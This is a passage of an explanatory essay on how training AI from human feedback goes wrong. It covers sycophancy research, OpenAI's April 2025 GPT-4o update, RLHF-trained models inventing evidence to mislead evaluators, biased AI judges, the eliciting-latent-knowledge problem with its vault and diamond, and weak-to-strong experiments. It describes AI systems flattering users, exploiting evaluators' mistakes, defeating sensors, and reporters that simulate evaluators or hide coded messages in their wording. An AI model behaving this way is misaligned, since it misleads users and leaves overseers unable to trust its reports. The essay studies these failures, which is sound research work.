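Knowing the evaluator's beliefs isn't always enough, because different values can produce identical feedback. In the software example, the evaluator can't tell whether a successful installation used the command that hides errors. Suppose they think 10% of successful installations used it. If every success is worth 10, the average value of a success is 10. If a success is worth 100 with the command and nothing without it, the average is also 10. The evaluator would make the same choices in both cases, but a model trained on the second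 set of values would always use the command.

Lang and Forré propose a more practical version, which describes the evaluator's beliefs through a few features of the behaviour instead of every detail. If an evaluator praised the robot hand because they believed it was holding the ball, developers should credit the praise to holding the ball and stop rewarding a hand that is merely in front of it. This method recovers the evaluator's values only if their beliefs vary enough. If an evaluator always believes that the hand is either both touching and holding the ball or doing neither, developers can't tell from the feedback which of the two the evaluator cares about.

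Lang and Forré suggest building the model of the evaluator's beliefs from a large AI model, but their theoretical paper doesn't test the idea. The method also needs a reliable account of what the hand really did. Without one, developers would have only a human simulator, a model that reports what its evaluator would believe.

### Evaluators who differ in ways the data leave out

Lang and colleagues assume a single evaluator with fixed values. They note that Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a different problem, in which the learning algorithm lacks relevant information, such as who each evaluator was. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), the paper by Siththaranjan and colleagues, calls this missing information "hidden context". Jury learning models each annotator separately, whereas an ordinary reward model gives each answer one score for everyone.

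For example, suppose 55% of evaluators prefer a short answer to a medium one and a medium one to a long one. The other 45% like the medium answer best, then the long one, then the short one. The short answer beats each of the others by 55% to 45%, and the medium answer beats the long one every time. If evaluators compare each pair equally often, the short answer wins 55% of its comparisons and the medium answer wins 72.5%. A reward model fitted to these choices ranks answers by their share of wins, so it puts the medium answer first, although most evaluators prefer the short one.

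Nobody decided that the medium answer should win, although it may be a sensible compromise. The ranking depends partly on which answers the developers happened to include. If they had left the long answer out of the comparisons, the short answer would have come first.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear, even when it isn't true. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also gave warmer feedback on an argument or a poem when users said they liked it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a later study in which asking "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten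 models and seven tasks.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether evaluators had rewarded this behaviour. They took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 describe how the two answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A simple statistical model then used these features to predict which answer evaluators chose. It was right for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and evaluators also favoured truthful answers.

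The researchers then wrote questions based on 266 common misconceptions and paired a convincing answer that agreed with the user with a correct one. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeable answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeable answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeable answer higher 45% of the time. Human evaluators without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. These evaluators were judging replies to somebody else, so flattery can't fully explain their mistakes. Some may have shared the misconception or been unable to tell which answer was true.

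Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning against this reward model. But best-of-N sampling with the same reward model made an earlier Claude model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer.

Shapira and colleagues offer an explanation for mixed results like these. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user for each question, and scored them with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Best-of-N sampling made the chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others, as their theory predicts. The overall effect of training therefore depends on the mix of questions.

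They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy, a penalty on replies that agree with a mistaken user. In the example of the confident wrong answer, a penalty of 0.85 would cancel the gap and return the chatbot to giving each answer half the time. This would prevent the damage from training but wouldn't make the chatbot more accurate than it was at the start. To apply the penalty, developers also need to know which users are mistaken, and for hard questions they may not.

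### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account, describes how the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

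OpenAI first said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In a later account, it said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

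Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' reaction and released it, a decision it later called wrong. None of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy.

The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings used in training. A version that had learned to win approval would do well on those ratings, much as the St George's program did well when the school compared it with its own selectors. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and said that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a release even when the user trials look good.

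### How much of the sycophancy comes from preferences

Two papers from late 2026 question whether human preferences are the main cause of sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used an AI grader to rate how much each answer agreed with the user in three datasets of human choices. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right, which isn't sycophancy.

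The difference also varied with the source of the comparisons. When users made false moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries, it was −2.3, a slight preference for less agreement. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that people who judge answers to their own questions reward sycophancy more because they may share the mistake in the question. The Chatbot Arena result fits this conjecture, but the collections differ in many other ways.

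A small preference can still have a large effect after optimisation. In the Anthropic data, evaluators chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with the rest tied. If two answers differed only in agreement, optimising on those figures with a β of 0.2 would take a chatbot from choosing the agreeable answer half the time to choosing it 85% of the time. Real answers differ in many ways, so this calculation shows only that the small difference doesn't rule out the preference data as a cause of agreeable answers.

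*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined the effects of training on three small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. The table shows the average results across the three models, with higher figures meaning more sycophancy.

| Behaviour | Before example conversations | After example conversations | After preference training | Finished model |
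|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validates or avoids challenging someone who wants advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. Sharma and colleagues had also noticed sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began.

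This is good evidence that preference training does not cause all sycophancy, but it is a weak test of whether preference training amplifies it. All three models learned from fixed pairs of answers instead of generating new answers and being trained to raise a reward model's score, so they had less opportunity to find answers that exploit evaluators' mistakes. Human preferences can also affect the example conversations. OpenAI describes its own examples as ideal responses written by people or by existing models, and an existing model may have learned sycophancy from earlier evaluators.

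The measurements are rough. *FIGS* (2026) reviewed 40 answers that an AI grader had flagged under the test used for the table's first row and found that 9 were valid corrections.

Newer models still give way to users, especially when the model is unsure of the answer. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compared questions on which a model's repeated answers split almost evenly with questions on which it always gave the same answer. Across ten models, a fairly confident opinion from the user had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on the first kind. Claude Opus 5 was an exception and didn't shift its answers on either kind. This pattern fits Shapira and colleagues' theory that training changes little where the starting model is already nearly certain, though *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* measured how finished models respond to pressure, not how training changed them. Most test questions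 are easy for the model, so an average score understates the problem on hard ones.

Sycophancy can also increase after training ends, and better preference labels wouldn't necessarily fix that. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

### Wrong answers that persuade evaluators

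Sycophancy tests usually measure whether a chatbot goes along with the user. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked a broader question in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, namely whether training makes wrong answers harder for people to detect. They used two tasks with known answers:

- In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes and access to the passage.
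- In the programming task, a model wrote a program. Evaluators had ten minutes and could run tests of their own.

The researchers trained small models with RLHF. Before and after training, 35 people evaluated the models' reading answers and 10 students evaluated their programs. For the reading task, the researchers tried both a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and one trained on judgments of similar arguments.

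| Task | Change in evaluators' approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. Evaluators used the full three minutes for reading questions before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterward, so they weren't getting lazy. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, including statistics. In the programming task, its wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on running a few tests, which the programs often passed.

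Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with the reading experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model did not receive the passage. When they reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. Because most questions were unanswerable and the reward model could not check answers against the passage, the model could learn only to sound persuasive.

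They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. This time training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers were more persuasive. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead people. They object only to using this experiment to measure how often models mislead people under normal training.

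The reading results therefore show what can happen when neither the model nor its reward model can find the truth. This may be common for future tasks that are too hard for evaluators, but it isn't ordinary RLHF. The programming results have held up somewhat better. The code also truncated roughly a third of the programming problems, and its limit on solution length may have encouraged dense programs, but Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that experiment.

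### Rewards that tests and proofs can check

For some tasks, developers can replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer, such as a test suite for code or a proof checker for formal proofs. No evaluator judges the answer, so the model can't learn to exploit an evaluator's mistakes. For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained a model using the true correctness of the answer as the reward. Its accuracy improved, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

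But the check has to cover what users want. In Wen and colleagues' main programming experiment, a program also computed the reward, but it ran only the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward to imitate their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63). A developer who used only those two tests for convenience would get much the same result as one who used hurried evaluators.

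Factual accuracy is harder to check than code. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a reward based on how many claims in an answer are supported by evidence. The reward counted true claims equally whether or not they were relevant to the question, so a model could raise its score by adding irrelevant ones.

Training on checkable tasks may not improve behaviour elsewhere either. Two of the models that Yang and colleagues tested, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, were trained on such tasks in a final stage. During that stage, OLMo 3's tendency to side with the user's opinion rose from 81.8% to 93.5%, the largest increase after preference training on any of the tests. Tülu 3's rose by 1.5 points. No program can check whether an opinion is right, so the rewards did not directly penalise agreeing with the user.

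### AI models as evaluators

Where no such check exists, developers can ask another AI model to judge the answers. That model can read more in three minutes than a person can and has no feelings to flatter, but it can still make systematic errors.

Formal proofs are useful for testing AI judges because a proof checker can establish which proof is valid. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) measured how often judges preferred a valid proof to one with a particular kind of flaw. Depending on the flaw, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 46% to 72% of the time and GPT-5.2 was right 26% to 46% of the time. Stronger models have come out since. RISE-Judge-7B, a small model built for judging, was right 96% of the time when the flawed proof contained Python code but 0% when it was long-winded. Best-of-N sampling with that judge would favour long-winded wrong proofs.

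Similar problems occur with longer documents. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), well over half of AI judges' mistakes in grading research reports came from weighing something other than the grading criteria, such as structure or specific-looking details. In these cases, the judges had often described the reports accurately.

A judge's instructions can also introduce a bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, including empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy. They trained a small language model with a judge whose grading rules emphasised one of these values, and compared it with a model whose judge's rules played that value down. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising the values had raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it.

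Keeping only the answers that several judges agree on doesn't remove mistakes they share. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked at 20 suspicious questions from the factuality part of RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models. Two AI judges had agreed on all 20 labels, but about half were wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same argument about people, who may develop a shared bias when they work under the same conditions.

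AI can help human evaluators by writing tests, pointing out flaws or arguing the other side. Wen and colleagues recommend more research on this, but note that most studies haven't tested such help on subtle errors that mislead people. An assistant that catches obvious mistakes could improve an evaluator's average accuracy while missing the errors that training is most likely to reinforce.

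## Eliciting latent knowledge: training a model to report what it knows

A second camera would probably have caught the simulated robot hand, but a more capable system might find actions that fool two cameras, or ten. Its evaluators would then need another source of information, which might be the system itself. If it can predict exactly what the cameras will show after somebody tampers with them, its calculations probably take the tampering into account.

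In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how developers could train a model to report facts of this kind. They call the knowledge "latent" because it affects the model's predictions without appearing in them. Researchers usually call the problem ELK.

### The vault and the diamond

The 2021 report imagines a building that protects a diamond from thieves. It has a camera and a great many locks, motors and other devices, which are too complicated for a person to operate. An AI system runs them as follows:

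1. A predictor takes the camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow.
2. People judge whether predicted videos look good, and another model learns to predict their judgments.
3. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the best predicted judgment.

Some sequences of actions keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and put a picture of it in front of the camera, which looks just as good on video. As in RLHF, the system optimises for what people approve of, so the search does not penalise the second kind of plan.

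Christiano and colleagues support installing several independent sensors but don't want to depend on them. The owner might have to keep adding sensors while the vault's own AI kept finding plans that defeated them.

It would be better if the owner could ask, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A "no" would be enough to reject a plan, even if nobody understood how the theft worked. Developers therefore add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in words. They train it on cases that people can judge with confidence, such as videos in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will still answer correctly when the plans become too complicated for people to check. Christiano described this approach earlier in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*.

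The 2021 report doesn't formally define what a predictor "knows", but it lists some signs. Part of the predictor's calculation should reliably track the fact, and this should make its predictions more accurate. A predictor shows both signs if it predicts that the camera will show a diamond because it has calculated that a thief will install a fake screen.

### Two reporters with the same training score

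To make the problem precise, Christiano and colleagues suppose the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities for how each variable depends on the ones that point to it. Anyone who observes some of the variables can calculate probabilities for the rest. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The human net might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country".

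A direct translator converts the predictor's inferences into the human variables. To report the diamond's location, it finds the point in space that contains the diamond and gives that point's human category. A human simulator uses only the camera's view, the actions and the predicted video to predict what a person who saw them would conclude.

The table shows how each would answer the question about the diamond.

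| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a badly fitted screen | The diamond, with the edge of the screen visible | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect screen | The diamond | No | Yes |

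People can label the first three cases correctly, but the two reporters give identical answers on them, so the labels don't favor either reporter in training. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an essay for general readers, describes the model as choosing between them for "inscrutable AI reasons" or by flipping a coin.

Adding the fourth case to the training data would make things worse. People who judge it from the video will answer "yes", so training will penalize the direct translator for answering correctly.

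### How many wrong labels training can tolerate

Random mistakes in the labels lower both reporters' scores about equally, because neither reporter can predict them. But the human simulator repeats systematic mistakes, so those lower only the direct translator's score. If the reporters would otherwise score the same, a single systematic mistake is enough to make the simulator score higher.

Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside. They argue that a method that made training favour the translator when the labels were perfect would still do so with a few wrong labels. Suppose a penalty lowers the simulator's score by 50 points more than the translator's, and each systematic mistake in the labels lowers the translator's score by one point. Training still favours the translator if there are fewer than 50 such mistakes. With a million examples, that means an error rate below one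 in 20,000.

Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to stay within such a margin, and think that even one error in a billion might be achievable with enough care. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is clearly better. They could train AI critics to point out how a label might be wrong, and drop any case where the person then becomes unsure. They could also recheck the few examples that have an unusually large effect on which reporter training produces.

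That seems optimistic, because dropping doubtful cases removes mistakes that people feel unsure about, but people who share a misconception feel sure. A lot therefore depends on the critics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the same problem earlier, worried more about bad labels and expected them to cause trouble for sufficiently powerful AI.

### Labels from people who know more

The 2021 report tests each idea with a game between a "builder", who proposes a training method, and a "breaker", who looks for a possible situation in which the method would produce a bad reporter. One such situation, even an unlikely one, is enough to defeat the method.

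The builder might start by getting labels from someone who knows more than the video shows. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool colleagues who are watching, and then says what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could discover. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. The observers check for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and see nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observers gets this case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

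The breaker replies that a reporter could simulate a more patient person, who checks for all 100 flaws. That reporter would match the operator's labels perfectly but would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but then the reporter could simulate the better-informed people. Christiano and colleagues doubt that people can always be taught everything the model knows, because training a network to predict something may be much easier than training one that can also explain it.

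Another option is to train on a series of evaluators, each better than the last, and hope that the model can extend the series to a perfect one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) does this with language models by telling the model during training how good the oversight is, then asking it, when it is used, to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* had objected to earlier proposals of this type because, if training includes evaluators numbered 1 to 10, the data don't determine what evaluator 1,000 would say. The model may treat the number as a mistake, or answer as a somewhat better evaluator who can still be fooled.

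### Penalties on how the reporter works

Since correct labels can't separate the two reporters, the builder can try to penalise something about how the simulator works.

One idea is to penalise complexity, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a way to find each human concept in the predictor. But the translator may need to grow as the predictor becomes more detailed. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, forming some patterns that travel across the grid. Suppose the people in this world see only rough cell counts and recognise a pattern by how it moves, while the predictor tracks every cell. Translating a pattern of five cells is easy. For a pattern of 10,000 cells, the people's rule may still be as short as "it moves diagonally", but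 the translator has to store the arrangement of all 10,000 cells, so the simulator is simpler once the pattern is large enough.

The builder could penalise computing time instead. A simulator has to work out what a person would conclude, whereas a translator can look up results that the predictor has already calculated. The breaker replies that in a predictor with, say, ten trillion variables, looking things up could take longer than simulating a person. That objection would fail only if the training questions were so hard that simulating a person's reasoning took a long time too. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that someone might find such questions, so they consider this idea more promising than the penalty on complexity.

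A related penalty increases with how far through the predictor's calculation the reporter has to read. The translator can answer once the predictor has calculated that the thief takes the diamond, while the simulator has to wait for the finished video. But suppose a thief rigs the camera perfectly before deciding whether to steal anything. People are then certain to think the diamond is safe, even though its fate is still undecided. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as either the diamond is safe or people are certain to think so will finish earlier than the translator and incur a smaller penalty.

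In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the 2021 report, offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. Some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state. If two situations produce the same video but the thief takes the diamond in only one, a translator reports the theft where it happened, while a simulator gives the same answer in both.

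However, a reporter can use the internal state to generate random numbers. If a person who saw the video would think there was a 10% chance of tampering, the reporter could report tampering in a random tenth of such cases. Its answers would depend on the internal state but would not indicate whether tampering had occurred.

Other entrants proposed rewarding answers only if they helped a second AI with a task, such as reconstructing the predictor's state. A reporter could pass this test by hiding a code in its choice of words. If developers removed any variation in wording, the reporter could hide the code in claims that the video can't confirm or refute, such as claims about events on the far side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to proposals that only this second trick could defeat, because the trick requires a more pessimistic assumption about what a reporter could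 do.

Nearly all these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler or faster than translating the predictor's calculations. If translating is simpler or faster for the models that companies build, a simple penalty might work.

### Truthful answers and honest answers

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) expressed the problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams. These diagrams show facts as circles, decisions as squares and scores as diamonds, with arrows for what influences what. An arrow from a fact to a decision means that the decision-maker can see that fact.

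In one of their examples, an AI reads weather reports and answers questions about them. Sunshine affects the temperature, rainfall and wind in the reports, so the AI can make a good guess about how sunny it was. But nobody measured the sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the AI's score. Developers can reward an answer about sunshine only for matching what they themselves infer.

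Friedl and colleagues call an AI's answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the answer that the AI's own model of the world makes most probable. For example, a football referee relies on assistants who are right 99% of the time. If the assistants make a mistake and the referee repeats it, the decision is honest but not truthful. The same is true if another referee overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes that the assistants have taken bribes, since he had the information but a false picture of the world.

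Friedl and colleagues prove that honest answers and truthful answers are the same for a sufficiently capable AI with enough information to settle the question. If true answers are rewarded, even an AI that is sometimes wrong does best by giving its best guess. An evaluator who could always see the truth could therefore reward honesty by rewarding true answers, but real evaluators can reward only answers they believe to be true.

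### If evaluators make learnable mistakes

According to the first theorem, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluation. An agent is robustly capable if it gives the highest-scoring answers in every situation under consideration. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth.

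Friedl and colleagues use the example of an AI that learns from an engineer's labels to say whether computer code is correct. Suppose that 80 of every 100 programs of a certain kind have a fault, and that the engineer passes all 20 sound programs but notices only 56 of the faults. An AI that can't tell these programs apart can match at most 56% of the engineer's verdicts, which it does by calling every program faulty. If the engineer had noticed fewer than 50 faults, the AI would have scored higher by calling every program correct, and it would have made the same kind of mistake as the model that flagged every post with the slang word.

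A more capable AI might find every fault and also recognise the 24 that the engineer will miss. It would match 76% of the engineer's verdicts if it honestly reported what it found, and 100% if it predicted what the engineer would say. A stronger model can thus learn to predict mistakes that seem random to a weaker one, so labels that were good enough to train one model may teach its successor to be dishonest.

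The proof covers only the situations that occur in training. An AI that had learned to tell the truth about everything except this kind of program could score just as well in those situations, and the theorem doesn't show which of the two rules it would follow elsewhere. The theorem also assumes that the AI's answers affect only its score. This isn't quite true of the vault, where the owner's decision depends on the answer.

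### If the labels are perfect

In the second theorem, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in another situation. If the training method does not favor one robustly capable agent over another, it may produce an agent that simulates the evaluation instead of an honest agent.

If the engineer labels only simple programs and gets them all right, a model scores the same whether it reports if the code is correct or predicts what the engineer would say. The two answers differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is where a user most needs help. Friedl and colleagues prove the theorem by considering an AI that matches the evaluator in every situation, including those that never occur in training. Its training score is perfect, so an indifferent method may produce it.

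This argument depends mostly on the assumption of indifference, which is that training could produce either AI, for all the developers know. The same reasoning would show that training may produce a model that answers every question correctly until a certain year and then says "banana". Christiano and colleagues give almost the same example of a failure they expect ordinary training to avoid, since training tends to favour simpler rules. The human simulator is a more serious worry because it is also a fairly simple rule.

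So the theorem shows that perfect labels alone can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show how likely dishonesty is. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. That claim doesn't follow from the theorem if the training method is known to favour simple rules and honesty is the simplest rule that fits the labels.

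### Whether truth is the simpler rule

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge (Burns, Ye, et al)* asked what rules out an easy solution. If developers reward a model for honesty and their rewards are usually correct, it might simply learn to report what it has worked out about the world. The commenter thinks the usual reply is that a solution has to work in the worst case, which doesn't show that the easy method would fail in practice.

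*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites work that recovered information about whether statements are true from simple patterns in a language model's internal numbers. If the truth is that easy to read, a direct translator could be short and fast.

On the other hand, a language model trained to predict human writing must already be good at predicting what people will say, including when they are wrong. A reporter could reuse that ability instead of building its own model of human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues considered this possibility but focused on reporters that model people independently, because they expected a fix for that problem to cover this one too. For today's language models, the possibility of reuse weakens the argument that reporting the truth is simpler than simulating a person, since the model already contains much of what a simulator needs. Which is simpler may vary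 by subject, and experiments on real models are a better way to find out than argument.

### The case for planning for the worst

Christiano and colleagues focus on the worst case because they fear a method that works for human-level AI could stop working soon afterwards, leaving no time to develop another. Testing ideas on paper is also fast. But the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that this approach may "completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models". Some counterexamples are also unrealistic, including, as the 2021 report acknowledges, a predictor that works from ever lower levels of physics.

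In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. According to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, the group has since changed its agenda. The lack of a solution is a reason to doubt that anyone can soon guarantee honesty, but it is weak evidence about how often ordinary training fails.

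The 2021 report also describes a fallback for developers who have to use a powerful system without a full solution. They would train many reporters with different penalties, labels and labellers, and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter warned of tampering. Only one reporter would need to be a direct translator. If each of 20 reporters had an independent 10% chance of being one, there would be an 88% chance of having at least one. That chance could be far lower if the same feature of training pushed all 20 towards simulating people, so the reporters need to differ. The method also fails if developers reward any reporter for raising alarms, because a warning would then no longer be good evidence of tampering.

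### When the model's concepts differ from ours

A direct translator needs something in the predictor that corresponds to the human concept. Friedl and colleagues assume the AI and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and acknowledge that without this assumption it may be unclear what an honest answer would be.

Christiano and colleagues describe people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI that models viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and someone asks the AI whether there was miasma. The AI has no concept of miasma, but "yes" is a reasonable answer if the guests had flu, because these people use "miasma" to mean whatever usually causes such outbreaks. If somebody had poisoned the guests, "yes" would be wrong, although the people asking might still believe that answer.

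Some questions have clear answers even when an AI and a person use different concepts. An AI might describe a room entirely in terms of changing physical fields, with no variable for "the chair". If someone secretly replaces the chair with an identical one, saying that nothing has happened to it is still plainly wrong. Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to questions like this. They argue that answers to these questions may be enough to keep people safe while people work out harder questions for themselves.

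Even for clear questions, a mismatch between the model's concepts and ours makes honest answers harder to train. Christiano and colleagues worry more about a model whose internal workings have no short description in human terms than about one that differs from us in a simple way, such as by representing atoms instead of objects. Translating the model's knowledge into human terms could then take such a long description that simulating a person would be much easier, as with the large patterns in the Game of Life.

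Giving people access to the predictor's model might not help, because they might not be able to find the diamond in it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of a simulation of our universe from the aliens who run it. People could watch themselves in the simulation and might learn to locate familiar objects much faster than they could have discovered the underlying rules. But nobody has a general method for confirming that they have matched the code to the right objects. Christiano and colleagues couldn't say whether this kind of mismatch made up 5% or 50% of the remaining problem. Much of the rest concerns models that learn or plan internally.

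### Whether the problem is really interpretability or science

Some critics think that ELK is one of two other problems, depending on what the developers want. If they want the truth about the vault, whether or not the predictor has worked it out, they need better instruments and theories. That is a problem for science, which AI could help to automate. If they want to know what the predictor has worked out, right or wrong, they need to understand its internal calculations through interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs.

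The argument for interpretability is that labels show whether an answer is right but not which part of the network it should come from. A large predictor has so many internal numbers that some combination of them may match every label about the diamond by accident. A reporter that used this combination would fit the labels but misread what the predictor knows. One suggested remedy is to train the reporter on the work of experts who have traced what particular parts of the network do, beginning early in the predictor's training, when the network is easier to understand. The reporter's answers would then have to depend on how the network works, but it would also learn any systematic errors the experts made.

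The Alignment Research Center has also moved toward interpretability, and describes its research as an attempt to combine it with formal verification, which means proving mathematically how a program behaves. But Christiano and colleagues don't think interpretability avoids the original difficulty. If a single internal number tracks whether the diamond is there, researchers could find it by inspection, and training could produce a reporter that uses it. In hard cases, several interpretations of the network will fit what researchers can check, and one of them may track whether people would think the diamond is there. Researchers need a rule for choosing between these interpretations, and a rule that worked could also be used as a penalty when training the reporter.

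They also need cases on which to test the rule. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that a detector of strategic deception can't be properly evaluated without examples known to be deceptive or honest, and that researchers don't yet have enough of them. A human simulator can give false answers without any strategy, but the same shortage affects the vault, because somebody has to know that hidden tampering took place to check whether a method detects it. The operator who exploited flaw 9 can supply such a case, but people can only create these cases for flaws they can find.

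## Experiments with deliberately flawed supervisors

Researchers can also create test cases by training a language model on questions whose answers they know, with some labels deliberately wrong. They set the correct answers aside so they can measure how often the model repeats the wrong labels and whether any method recovers the correct answers.

### A strong model trained by a weak one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the human evaluator. Working at OpenAI, they trained three models for each task:

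1. The supervisor is a small model trained on correct labels. It then labels new examples and makes mistakes.
2. The student is a larger model trained on the supervisor's labels.
3. The ceiling is the same larger model trained on correct labels, which shows what it can do with a perfect supervisor.

Their score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

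If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 50%. A student that copied every label, including the mistakes, would score 0, and ordinary training with unlimited data should produce such a student.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in training as the smallest.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training |
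|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on topics such as ethics and common sense | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and up to 40% or more when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but they did worst on reward modeling, the task that matters most for RLHF. Training a series of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before, helped with the chess puzzles, but only a little with the language questions and not at all with the reward models.

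### How much the student copied

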